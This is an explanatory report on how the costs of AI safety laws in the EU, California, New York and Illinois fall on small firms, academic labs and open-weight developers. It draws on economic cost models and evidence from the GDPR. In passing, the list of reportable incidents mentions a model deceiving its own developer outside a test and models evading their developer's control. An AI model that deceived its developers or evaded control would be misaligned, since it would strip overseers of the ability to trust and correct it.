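# How the costs of AI safety rules fall on startups, academic labs and open-weight developers

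## Who has to follow AI safety rules, and what do the rules ask for?

AI safety rules are laws that require AI developers to look for serious dangers in their systems, take precautions, and tell the authorities or the public what they found. Most of these laws are new. The European Union began applying its AI Act in February 2025, California's law on the most powerful models took effect in January 2026, and a similar one in New York starts in January 2027. Compliance takes engineers, lawyers, computing time and sometimes outside auditors, which a company with thousands of employees can provide more easily than a company with ten. Openness also matters, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, rather than keeping it on its own servers, cannot recall it.

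### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes them as the files that contain what the AI learned. Anyone who has these files effectively has the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users reach the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). Because every request passes through the developer's service, the developer can log it, refuse it, suspend the customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online, where people can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't see how they use it. Releasing the weights alone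 doesn't make a model fully open source, and many open-weight developers withhold the training data and code.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that the model drafts new ones in the hospital's style. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. Anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights, including people who want to remove the developer's safeguards.

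Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just short of 10²⁵, the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", and less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ that the US state laws use. Lawmakers can set thresholds in FLOP because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, long before anyone knows what the model can do. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the total also includes the compute for any fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model.

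### Five kinds of developer

Large closed developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most powerful models and sell access to them. Large open-weight developers have comparable resources but publish the weights of at least some models, as Alibaba does with Qwen and Meta did for years with Llama. Some startups also train their own models, as the French company Mistral did in its first years, but only some of them publish the weights.

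Far more firms build products on other companies' models instead of training their own from scratch. They use the models through an API or download the weights, sometimes fine-tuning them. A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants is typical. Universities and non-profits are the last group. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the weights, data and code of its OLMo models so that other researchers can study them.

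The legal categories do not match these five, and a small firm's obligations can depend more on what its product does than on how much computing went into the underlying model. In the three US state laws, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A firm that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The company with the applicant-ranking software is therefore outside that law, but if it sells in Europe, its software is high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

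### Five kinds of duty

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. Most also include security and incident reporting, but they differ on outside audits. These duties involve five kinds of work for a developer. Four cost roughly the same however many people use the model. The fifth, monitoring after release, costs more as use grows and depends most on the developer keeping control of the model.

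Testing before release means checking whether a model could contribute to the harms that a law names. The state laws focus on "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property losses. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Neither California nor New York prescribes particular tests. Justine Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that this leaves open how much testing is enough. The cost is mainly fixed for each model, so total costs are higher for a firm that releases many models. An open-weight developer can test as well as a closed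 one, since the work comes before release. But when a test reveals a danger and the obvious remedy is a filter on the developer's own service, that filter doesn't cover people who have downloaded the weights.

Documentation is the most predictable of the costs and almost entirely fixed. Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering basics such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. They must also publish a framework on ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds and who in the company is responsible for the process. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Registration is also part of this cost, and Gluck notes that New York will charge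 large developers a share of the state's cost of running the programme. Developers can complete all this paperwork without controlling a model after its release, although a framework can contain promises that require such control.

The state laws also require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering. The costs of access controls, secure hardware and security staff are mostly fixed, though they grow somewhat as copies spread across more data centres. A closed developer has this duty for as long as its model is worth stealing, but an open-weight developer's duty ends in practice on the day it publishes the weights, because it no longer holds the only copies.

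Monitoring and incident reporting are really two jobs. A closed developer that scans requests for signs of misuse pays a little for each request and more for the staff who review what the scan flags, so that cost is variable. Reporting needs a procedure and someone on call, which is a fixed cost. The incidents that count are narrow:

- theft of or tampering with weights that leads to death or injury
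- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A closed developer can consult its logs, but an open-weight developer may learn of an incident from the news. Under the Illinois text, the 72 hours start only once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident happened. Reporting rules therefore depend far less than monitoring rules on the developer having control of a model after release.

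Outside audit is the most contested duty. Lawmakers in California and New York put a form of mandatory outside review into their bills and then removed it, and the EU AI Act does not require third-party evaluations either, according to CSIS. Illinois kept the requirement, and from 2028 a large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor may have no financial stake in the company, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The cost is mainly fixed and falls only on firms above the $500 million threshold. The auditor needs access to records and staff, which an open-weight developer can provide as easily as any other developer.

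### The regimes and their dates

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | Who must comply | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk track | Firms whose AI serves listed sensitive uses or forms part of regulated products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring | To come: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
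| EU AI Act, general-purpose track | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; testing, security and incident reports for systemic-risk models | In force since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force since 1 January 2026 |
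| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, registration | To come: 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly audit | To come: 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| China, generative AI filing | Providers of public-facing services that can influence public opinion | Security assessment and filing with the authorities | In force since 15 August 2023 |

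The EU's high-risk track depends on what a system is for, and its general-purpose track depends on what kind of model a company supplies. A company can be on both. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, so further delays in the standards will not move them. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though the rules are stricter for systems meant for public authorities. The Act also gives small firms some relief.

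General-purpose providers have no such wait. The EU's AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Andreas Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newest rule under the Act, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, started applying on 2 December.

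New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities and California does not, but the difference has little effect for now. Only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

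Congress has passed no statute that binds frontier developers on safety. Existing federal measures are voluntary and include a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release, and the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, confirmed in November that the bills for mandatory audits, testing and incident reporting had not become law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the three frontier laws remain on the books.

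The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in the summer of 2026, would cover only developers above 10²⁶ FLOP. In its original form, it would also stop states from adding their own obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Technology companies have long wanted a single set of national rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for these companies, told a panel in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. His examples were online age checks and differing definitions of AI products. His complaint is weaker against the frontier laws, which share the same thresholds and don't cover most small firms.

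Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it, possibly without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If it passed in that form, a large developer might still have to meet Illinois's audit rules as well as the federal ones.

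## Why would the same rule cost a small firm more than a large one?

A safety framework takes roughly the same work to write at a company that sells €2 million of software a year as at one that sells €20 billion. The smaller company has to pay for that work out of far less money. Economists put the point in a short formula. Let F be the fixed cost of complying with a rule for a year, v the variable cost per euro of revenue, and R the firm's annual revenue. The firm spends F + vR in total. As a share of its revenue, that comes to:

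(F + vR) / R = F/R + v

v is the same for every firm, while F/R shrinks as revenue grows. Suppose F is €200,000 and v is 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real AI rule.

| Annual revenue | Total spending | F/R | v | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million | €210,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| €200 million | €1.2 million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| €20 billion | €100.2 million | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.501% |

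The largest firm spends nearly 500 times as much on compliance as the smallest, but the share of revenue it spends is only about one-twentieth as large. The fixed cost, F, accounts for the whole difference between those shares. If v, the cost that rises with revenue, doubled to 1%, every firm would pay another half a percent of its revenue, and the gap between the smallest and the largest would stay at ten percentage points. Most of the paperwork in AI safety laws belongs in F, and scanning users' requests belongs in v.

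In this example, a small firm with a 10% profit margin would lose all its profit. It can't simply raise its prices to make up the loss, because its large competitor needs to raise prices by only half a percent to cover the cost, and customers can switch. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up bearing a cost. Customers tend to bear the part that all competitors pay, through higher prices, while small firms' owners tend to bear the extra that only small firms pay, by earning less or closing the business.

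In practice F is higher for a large firm, which has more products, models and offices to cover. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If the €20 billion firm's fixed cost were 100 times as high as the €2 million firm's, it would still be only 0.1% of revenue, compared with 10% for the smaller firm. As long as compliance costs grow more slowly than revenue, larger firms spend a smaller share of their revenue on them.

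### Expertise, timing and standards

The formula treats an hour of compliance work as equally productive everywhere, so it understates the small firm's disadvantage. A large company has lawyers who already know how to read a new regulation and can apply what they learn to dozens of products. At a ten-person company, a founder reads it in the evening or pays an outside lawyer by the hour. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that small firms can often absorb a new tax without new staff because they already file tax returns, while AI-specific rules may require them to hire a compliance team.

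Small developers described this problem after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. When asked what made compliance difficult, 85% listed administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the regulation's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably understates these difficulties.

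A startup often has to comply before it has sold anything. Its revenue R is then zero, so F/R has no finite value, and the money for compliance comes from investors. In a model by Janßen and colleagues, a developer launches a new app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of development. Regulation raises that cost and may also reduce the expected revenue. Someone who expects €60,000 from an app that costs €50,000 to build will launch it, but will drop the idea if compliance adds €15,000. The owner of an existing app has already spent the development money and knows the revenue, so the only question is whether the remaining revenue covers the cost of bringing the app into line. The model predicts that new launches fall as soon as developers know a law is coming, and that existing products disappear when it takes effect.

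Developers are bad at predicting which products will succeed, so the launches that a rule prevents include some products that would have failed anyway and some that would have been hits.

Investors also may not know how large F will be. An unclear law might turn out to require a short document or a year of testing, and a small company has less money to cover an unexpected expense. Penalties can add to the worry. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €20 million for any firm with revenue below €500 million. For the €2 million firm, that's ten years of sales. Regulators rarely impose fines near the maximum on a firm of that size, but an investor has to consider the possibility. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) cites Jia and colleagues (2021), who found that venture capital and angel investment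 in technology companies fell after the GDPR.

In the EU, a good part of F depends on technical standards. The AI Act states its high-risk requirements broadly, and two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are turning them into detailed specifications. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports on interviews with 23 AI providers, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. It counts about 35 planned standards and estimates that implementing one takes 6 to 12 months. Large multinationals, many from outside Europe, dominate the committees that write the standards. One engineer sent to the meetings is a tenth of a ten-person company's staff but a negligible share of a multinational's. The multinational can also argue for specifications that match what it already does, which lowers its own F. The evidence for this is thin, though, and it comes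 from interviews run by two groups with an interest in lighter rules. The German AI Association represents AI companies, and the General Catalyst Institute represents an investor in them.

### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can leave a large firm better off even though the firm has to pay to comply. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in 1983 under the name "raising rivals' costs". A firm gains from a cost increase if the market price rises by more than its own cost per unit does and it doesn't lose too many sales.

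In a hypothetical market, the smallest and largest firms from the table both sell a product for €100. The rule adds €10.50 to the small firm's cost per unit and 50 cents to the large firm's. Some small firms close, others charge more, and the market price rises to €103. The large firm now earns €2.50 more on each unit after paying for compliance, which is worth €500 million a year if it sells as many units as before. But if the price rises by only 30 cents, the large firm earns 20 cents less on each unit than it would without the rule.

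So the strategy works only where small firms' costs influence the price. If those firms have a tiny share of the market, or sell something different, their departure hardly changes what the large firm can charge. In AI, many small firms also build on a large developer's model and pay for every request, so the developer loses customers when they close. It gains mainly when costs rise for those who train competing models, including developers who give their weights away and so limit what anyone can charge for a similar closed model.

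A rule that costs small firms more can help large ones compete, so people are often suspicious when an incumbent supports regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. But an incumbent's gain is weak evidence of its motive, since a company can profit from a rule it opposed or from one it supported for good reasons.

### What US firms spend on compliance work

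Some factors favour small firms. An inspector with limited time may go to the large companies first, which lets a small one take less care. A company with one product and one office also has less to document. And lawmakers often write duties that begin or grow once a firm reaches a certain size, which economists call regulatory tiering. Under the $500 million revenue test in the US frontier laws, for example, a firm below the line doesn't face the same F.

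In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) give the most comprehensive evidence on whether these forces outweigh fixed costs. Firms don't publish what they spend on following rules, so they worked from job descriptions. They took 19,636 tasks from a US database of occupations and rated how closely each one concerns regulation. Compliance officers do a lot of such work, but nurse practitioners and insurance clerks do some too. They then combined the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory work.

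Trebbi and colleagues found that firms spent an average of 1.34% of wages on compliance under their narrowest definition, and 3.33% under a broad definition that includes tax compliance. On the narrow definition, mid-sized firms had the heaviest burden, and the smallest firms had a lighter one than the largest. The smallest firms spent about 1.1% of wages on compliance. The share peaked at 1.67% at around 500 employees, 18% above the level of the largest firms, which implies that those spent roughly 1.4%. The same pattern appears when firms are compared within an industry, and in 14 million job advertisements, where mid-sized firms ask for more compliance skills than small or large ones do for the same occupation.

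Small firms spent less because many rules exempted them, so the result only appears to contradict the formula. Lighter enforcement played no sizeable part. Trebbi and colleagues looked at 12 federal agencies and separated changes in the hours of work that an agency's rules demanded from changes in the number of regulatory staff it employed. They then sorted compliance tasks by which of the two each task tracked more closely. Tasks linked to the rules accounted for 97% of the gap between the smallest firms and those at the peak, while tasks linked to enforcement took about the same share of wages at firms of every size.

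Above 500 employees, few exemptions remain and the formula applies. Large firms give compliance work to specialists, whose share of that work nearly triples between firms of 50 and firms of 5,000 employees. Under a rule without exemptions, costs relative to firm size should fall as firms grow, starting with the smallest. An older study by Thomas Hopkins (1995), which Trebbi and colleagues cite, suggests this pattern. It covered paperwork and tax compliance, which few firms can avoid, and the smallest firms' costs were about twice the largest firms' as a share of turnover.

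The measure also misses some of the costs that matter most to a new company, including one-time work such as learning the rules and setting up systems, and fees for outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues consider the omission of these fees minor, because industry surveys put outside advice at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But those figures are industry-wide, and firms without a lawyer on staff are the most likely to buy advice. The 1.1% for the smallest firms is probably too low. The study also covers only existing firms, so it leaves out those that never started.

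An exemption only postpones the fixed cost until a growing firm crosses a threshold. A company of 500 people may then face the full set of rules without a much larger company's revenue. Some owners respond by keeping their firms small. Trebbi and colleagues review European research that finds too many firms below an efficient size and too few mid-sized ones.

### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR is the most studied recent example of a demanding technology law. It gives EU residents the right to see, correct, delete and move their personal data. Firms need a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data, and they must protect it and report breaches. Many must also appoint a data protection officer. The law applies to companies anywhere in the world that target people in the EU, from a two-person app studio to Google.

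Frey and Presidente measured the GDPR's effect on profits, using data on 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. They didn't know how much each firm sold in Europe, so they estimated its exposure from the share of output that its industry and country sold to EU consumers. They compared more and less exposed firms before and after 2018. Among information and communication technology firms, the profits of highly exposed companies fell by 2.1%. Their sales didn't change, but their non-recurring expenses and wage bills rose, which suggests that the damage came from compliance costs rather than lost customers. The effect was no longer statistically significant by 2019, which fits a one-off cost of new systems and procedures. Across all the industries in the sample, they found no significant effect on profits. These published estimates are much smaller than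 those in *The GDPR effect*, an earlier account of the research, in which Frey and Presidente reported an average loss of 8% across the full sample.

The results on firm size are mixed. When Frey and Presidente divided firms by sales, small and large ones fared about the same. When they divided them by number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms. When they divided them by total assets, the loss was statistically significant only for small firms. Frey and Presidente also urge caution because the database overrepresents large, productive companies. Their abstract says that smaller companies bore the main burden, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

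They also found that profits fell by about 2.2% at firms in industries that bought a lot of digital services from EU companies, apparently because the suppliers passed on their own costs. A startup that builds on another company's AI model could likewise pay for that company's safety testing through the API's price, even if the law exempts the startup.

Janßen and colleagues found the largest effects in their study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third within a year, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

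Most of the apps that left had few users, and together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage, so their disappearance alone did the public little harm. The fall in launches was more serious, because the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations dropped by 40%, almost as much as launches overall. This fits the idea that nobody could tell in advance which apps would succeed. In return, users got somewhat more privacy. Half of the apps launched before the GDPR asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, compared with about 44% of those launched afterwards.

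Janßen and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR affected developers nearly everywhere. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store, and the rates in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 37.7% to 50%. This could mean that the law had worldwide reach, or that something else caused some of the departures. Two findings support the first explanation. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as those that didn't, and launches on Apple's store also fell by about half. Still, much of the evidence that the law caused these changes is their timing. The study also counts apps rather than companies, and an app with few users may belong to a student or to a multinational. The result therefore shows that the law removed small products and discouraged new ones, but it is only indirect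 evidence about small firms.

A market can become more concentrated, meaning that a few firms hold a larger share of it, even if every small firm survives. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined the outside companies that supply more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the leading vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The fall in vendor use was temporary, according to Janßen and colleagues.

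In *Data minimization & concentration*, Johnson and Shriver give three possible reasons for the rise. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. Users may also consent more readily to a few familiar names. And websites worried about their own liability may choose a large vendor because they trust it to follow the law. Only the first reason depends on small vendors facing higher costs, so the 17% can't be used to measure F.

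*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, by Mert Demirer and colleagues, treats the GDPR as an increase in the cost of data, an input like labour or electricity. Data use generally grows with a business, so this kind of cost most burdens firms that depend heavily on data, whatever their size.

### How far privacy law resembles AI safety rules

Among AI rules, the EU AI Act's high-risk track is the most similar to the GDPR, because it can also apply to a ten-person company and requires both paperwork and internal procedures. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are much less similar. Their compute thresholds exclude nearly all small firms, so they couldn't cause anything like the exodus from the app store. Trebbi and colleagues' results are more useful for those laws, because the laws are tiered and one question is what happens to a company as it approaches the $500 million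 line.

The app figures probably overstate what to expect, even for the high-risk track. The GDPR both raised costs and reduced revenue. Advertising brought in just over two-thirds of app revenue during the study period, and consent rules made targeted advertising harder. In the survey of German developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. AI safety rules mostly don't affect a firm's source of income, so in the model they raise C₀ and keep Δ small. Many apps were also hobby projects or earned very little, so a modest compliance bill could exceed everything they would ever make. A company that sells recruitment software to employers has paying customers and can absorb a larger bill.

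AI rules impose more recurring costs than the GDPR. Much of the GDPR's cost was a one-time adjustment, and its effect on profits soon faded. Under AI rules, a developer has to repeat safety tests for each new model, and a firm with a high-risk product has to reassess it after a significant change. Because AI companies replace their models several times a year, they incur a good part of the fixed cost F each time.

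Buyers may also be more cautious about AI than website owners were about advertising software. A hospital that uses a high-risk system has legal duties under the AI Act, and it needs instructions and records from the supplier to meet them. It therefore has a reason to choose an established company with complete paperwork, and a small supplier could lose the sale even if it spent the same share of its revenue on compliance as a larger competitor.

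## How much does compliance cost a small firm, and why do the estimates disagree?

Published estimates of what the EU AI Act will cost one small or medium-sized firm run from under €200,000 to almost €4 million. Most are forecasts that reuse numbers from a single study of April 2021, when the Act was still a draft. The duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply until December 2027, so no firm has yet had to pay to meet them in full.

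### The 2021 study

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) forecast that complying with five proposed requirements would cost €29,277 a year. The European Commission commissioned the study from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. The researchers had no actual compliance costs to use, so they listed the tasks the requirements would create, took standard times for such tasks from tables the German government uses to measure red tape, and valued each hour at €32. This came to 343 hours, or €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data. Tests of accuracy and robustness made up over a third of the total.

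Renda and colleagues got the 17% by comparing this figure with the cost of developing a typical AI system, which they put at €170,000. That was a rough figure based on price guides that software and marketing firms had posted online. They didn't think the exact sum mattered, because they asked industry experts to judge the cost of compliance relative to the cost of development. A system that cost twice as much to build would count as two units, so its compliance would also cost twice as much. This part of the forecast therefore includes no fixed cost, and compliance adds the same 17% to the development cost of a small product as to that of a large one.

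The hourly rate matters more. Most experts at a workshop told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling pay for both the 343 hours and the part-time employee would bring the total to about €53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

But many companies already test their products and keep records. Renda and colleagues predicted that by 2025 firms would be doing 36% of the work anyway, which cuts the cost to €18,629, or 11%. They reached the 36% by assuming, rather than measuring, that companies in information technology, the sector that uses data most heavily, would avoid half the cost, and that less data-intensive sectors would avoid less at first and then catch up.

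Certification costs extra, and the study estimates the cost of two routes. A company can have an outside body examine a single product, for €16,800 to €23,000. It can instead set up a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, and have that audited. The study forecasts that a new system and the certification of one product would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. The yearly sum covers a full-time employee to look after the system (€62,400) and an annual audit (€9,000).

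The cheap route may not be available in practice. Experts told the researchers that certification bodies seldom examine software product by product, because nobody can test it exhaustively and the bodies fear being liable for a defect they missed. The figures for the expensive route rest largely on the experience of Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a 100-person company that brings one medical device to market. Of 11 people who answered a questionnaire about his numbers, six considered them the most realistic.

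### How 17% became €31 billion

In July 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation forecast that the draft Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and that AI investment would fall by almost 20% (*AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor, a technology news site, describes as pro-industry.

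The €31 billion figure can be reconstructed from the CEPS study. Renda and colleagues calculated what the five requirements would cost if they applied to every AI system in the EU and no company was already doing any of the work. On their faster forecast for the growth of the AI market, the costs for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. They then assumed that only 10% of AI would be high-risk, which reduces the total to €3.1 billion, and deducted the cost of work firms would do anyway, which leaves €2.4 billion. With slower market growth, the total is €1 billion.

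CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) says the Center ignored both corrections. That is correct, but the paper's totals leave out certification. Adding it doubles the forecast for 2025, from €726 million to about €1.45 billion.

The 17% is a share of the cost of developing one regulated system, at a company that does none of the required work already. People often misquote it as a share of all AI investment. DataGuidance's *EU*, a news item on a legal research service, gave it in the headline as a share of "total AI investment costs". The study forecast that compliance would cost 1.1% of all AI investment in the EU in 2025, or 2.2% with certification.

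The most important disagreement was over how much AI counts as high-risk. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to qualify. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the study's 10% figure was arbitrary, and that the sectors in which the draft listed high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. CEPS answered that the law covers only particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides admissions, but not a school's other software. CEPS's objection is a good one, and even Mueller's 35% would give a five-year cost of about €11 billion rather than €31 billion.

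A survey of startups suggested that a third or more of their systems might count as high-risk. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Commission, since startups may be more likely than the average company to build AI for hiring or medicine. The share matters a great deal for the total cost to the economy but much less for one small company, because if it sells a single product, that product is either high-risk or it isn't.

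A Commission official also told Tech Monitor that companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that in that case the law was unnecessary, and the official answered that protecting people's rights and safety could not be left to companies' goodwill. The Commission is right to leave work that companies would do without the law out of a cost estimate, because the law doesn't cause that expense. But the 36% deduction is a guess, and a startup that has never written down how it tests its software may face the whole 17%.

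The €31 billion figure is still in use. It appears in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry article in The Parliament Magazine published after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The article also says that members' compliance costs have risen by 13% in six years, but that increase covers regulation in general.

### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller's forecast for a single company is more defensible. He wrote that one high-risk product would cost a small business with a turnover of €10 million up to €400,000, cutting its profits by about 40%. CEPS objected that its numbers were different and that he had probably just added the €330,000 for setting up a quality system to the €71,400 for running it.

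But Renda and colleagues do the same calculation and get a first-year cost of €264,400 to €401,450 for a 100-person company that has no quality system. Mueller mistakenly applied the top of that range to a business with up to 50 employees, for which the study's highest figure is €319,000, so he overstated the small firm's maximum by about a quarter. By comparison, the €31 billion figure is more than ten times what CEPS's assumptions give.

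It matters more how many firms would have to build a quality system from nothing. The Commission official told Tech Monitor that such a firm would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the companies concerned already come under product safety law and have quality systems. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), the Commission left the cost of these systems out of its official impact assessment for this reason.

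That is plausible for a company that makes medical devices or lifts, but much less so for the ten-person company with the applicant-ranking software, which has probably never needed a product certificate. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that small firms are less likely to have a quality system, and that the initial expense could keep some of them out of the market. Mueller made a similar point in his reply to the Commission. If established companies already have these systems, the cost falls mainly on new ones.

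Both sides also left out some costs. Renda and colleagues excluded fees for outside lawyers and consultants, because these vary so much between firms, and did not estimate the cost of the months a company might wait for its certificate. They also omitted the cost of a risk management system, because their study predates the draft law's requirement for one. According to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the Center's analysis excludes lost investment and founders who move abroad. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's analysis, commented on the Center's, and listed points the Commission should explain in more detail.

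Industry figures of €320,000 to €600,000 also circulate, but they are of little use to a founder who doesn't know how many products and employees they cover, or whether they are for a company that already has a quality system.

### One company, four totals

In late 2022, while the Act was still a draft, the consultancy Intellera estimated the cost for one typical smaller company. *The AI Act*, by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, assumes a firm that develops AI, has 150 employees and revenue of about €23 million, and spends 15% of that revenue on research and development. It gives four forecasts of the firm's yearly costs: €3,977,779, €610,947, €301,200 and €229,444.

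The highest estimate comes from dividing the firm's entire revenue by €170,000, which gives about 135 AI units, and charging €29,277 for each. Adding €16,800 for certification brings the total to 17.3% of revenue, equivalent to 71 full-time jobs, or almost half the company's staff. Revenue is a poor basis because it also pays for sales, customer support and profit, and selling another copy of a product doesn't require testing it again.

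Using the €3.45 million spent on research and development instead of revenue reduces the number of units to about 20 and the total to €610,947. This still treats everything the company develops as high-risk. If only a tenth were, the same formula would give about €76,000.

For the €301,200 forecast, Pellegrino and colleagues gave up the 17% altogether. They added up three items:

- €146,400 a year for software subscriptions and a quality system
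- €138,000 for compliance work, which is 4% of spending on research and development
- €16,800 for certification

Pellegrino and colleagues took the 4% from the middle of a range of 2% to 6%. Using the ends of that range would change the total to €232,200 or €370,200. The €146,400 includes CEPS's €71,400 for a quality system, which they treat as a software fee, although most of that money is an employee's salary in the CEPS study. They also left out one-off setup costs, so the €301,200 is an estimate for an ordinary year at a company that already has its systems in place.

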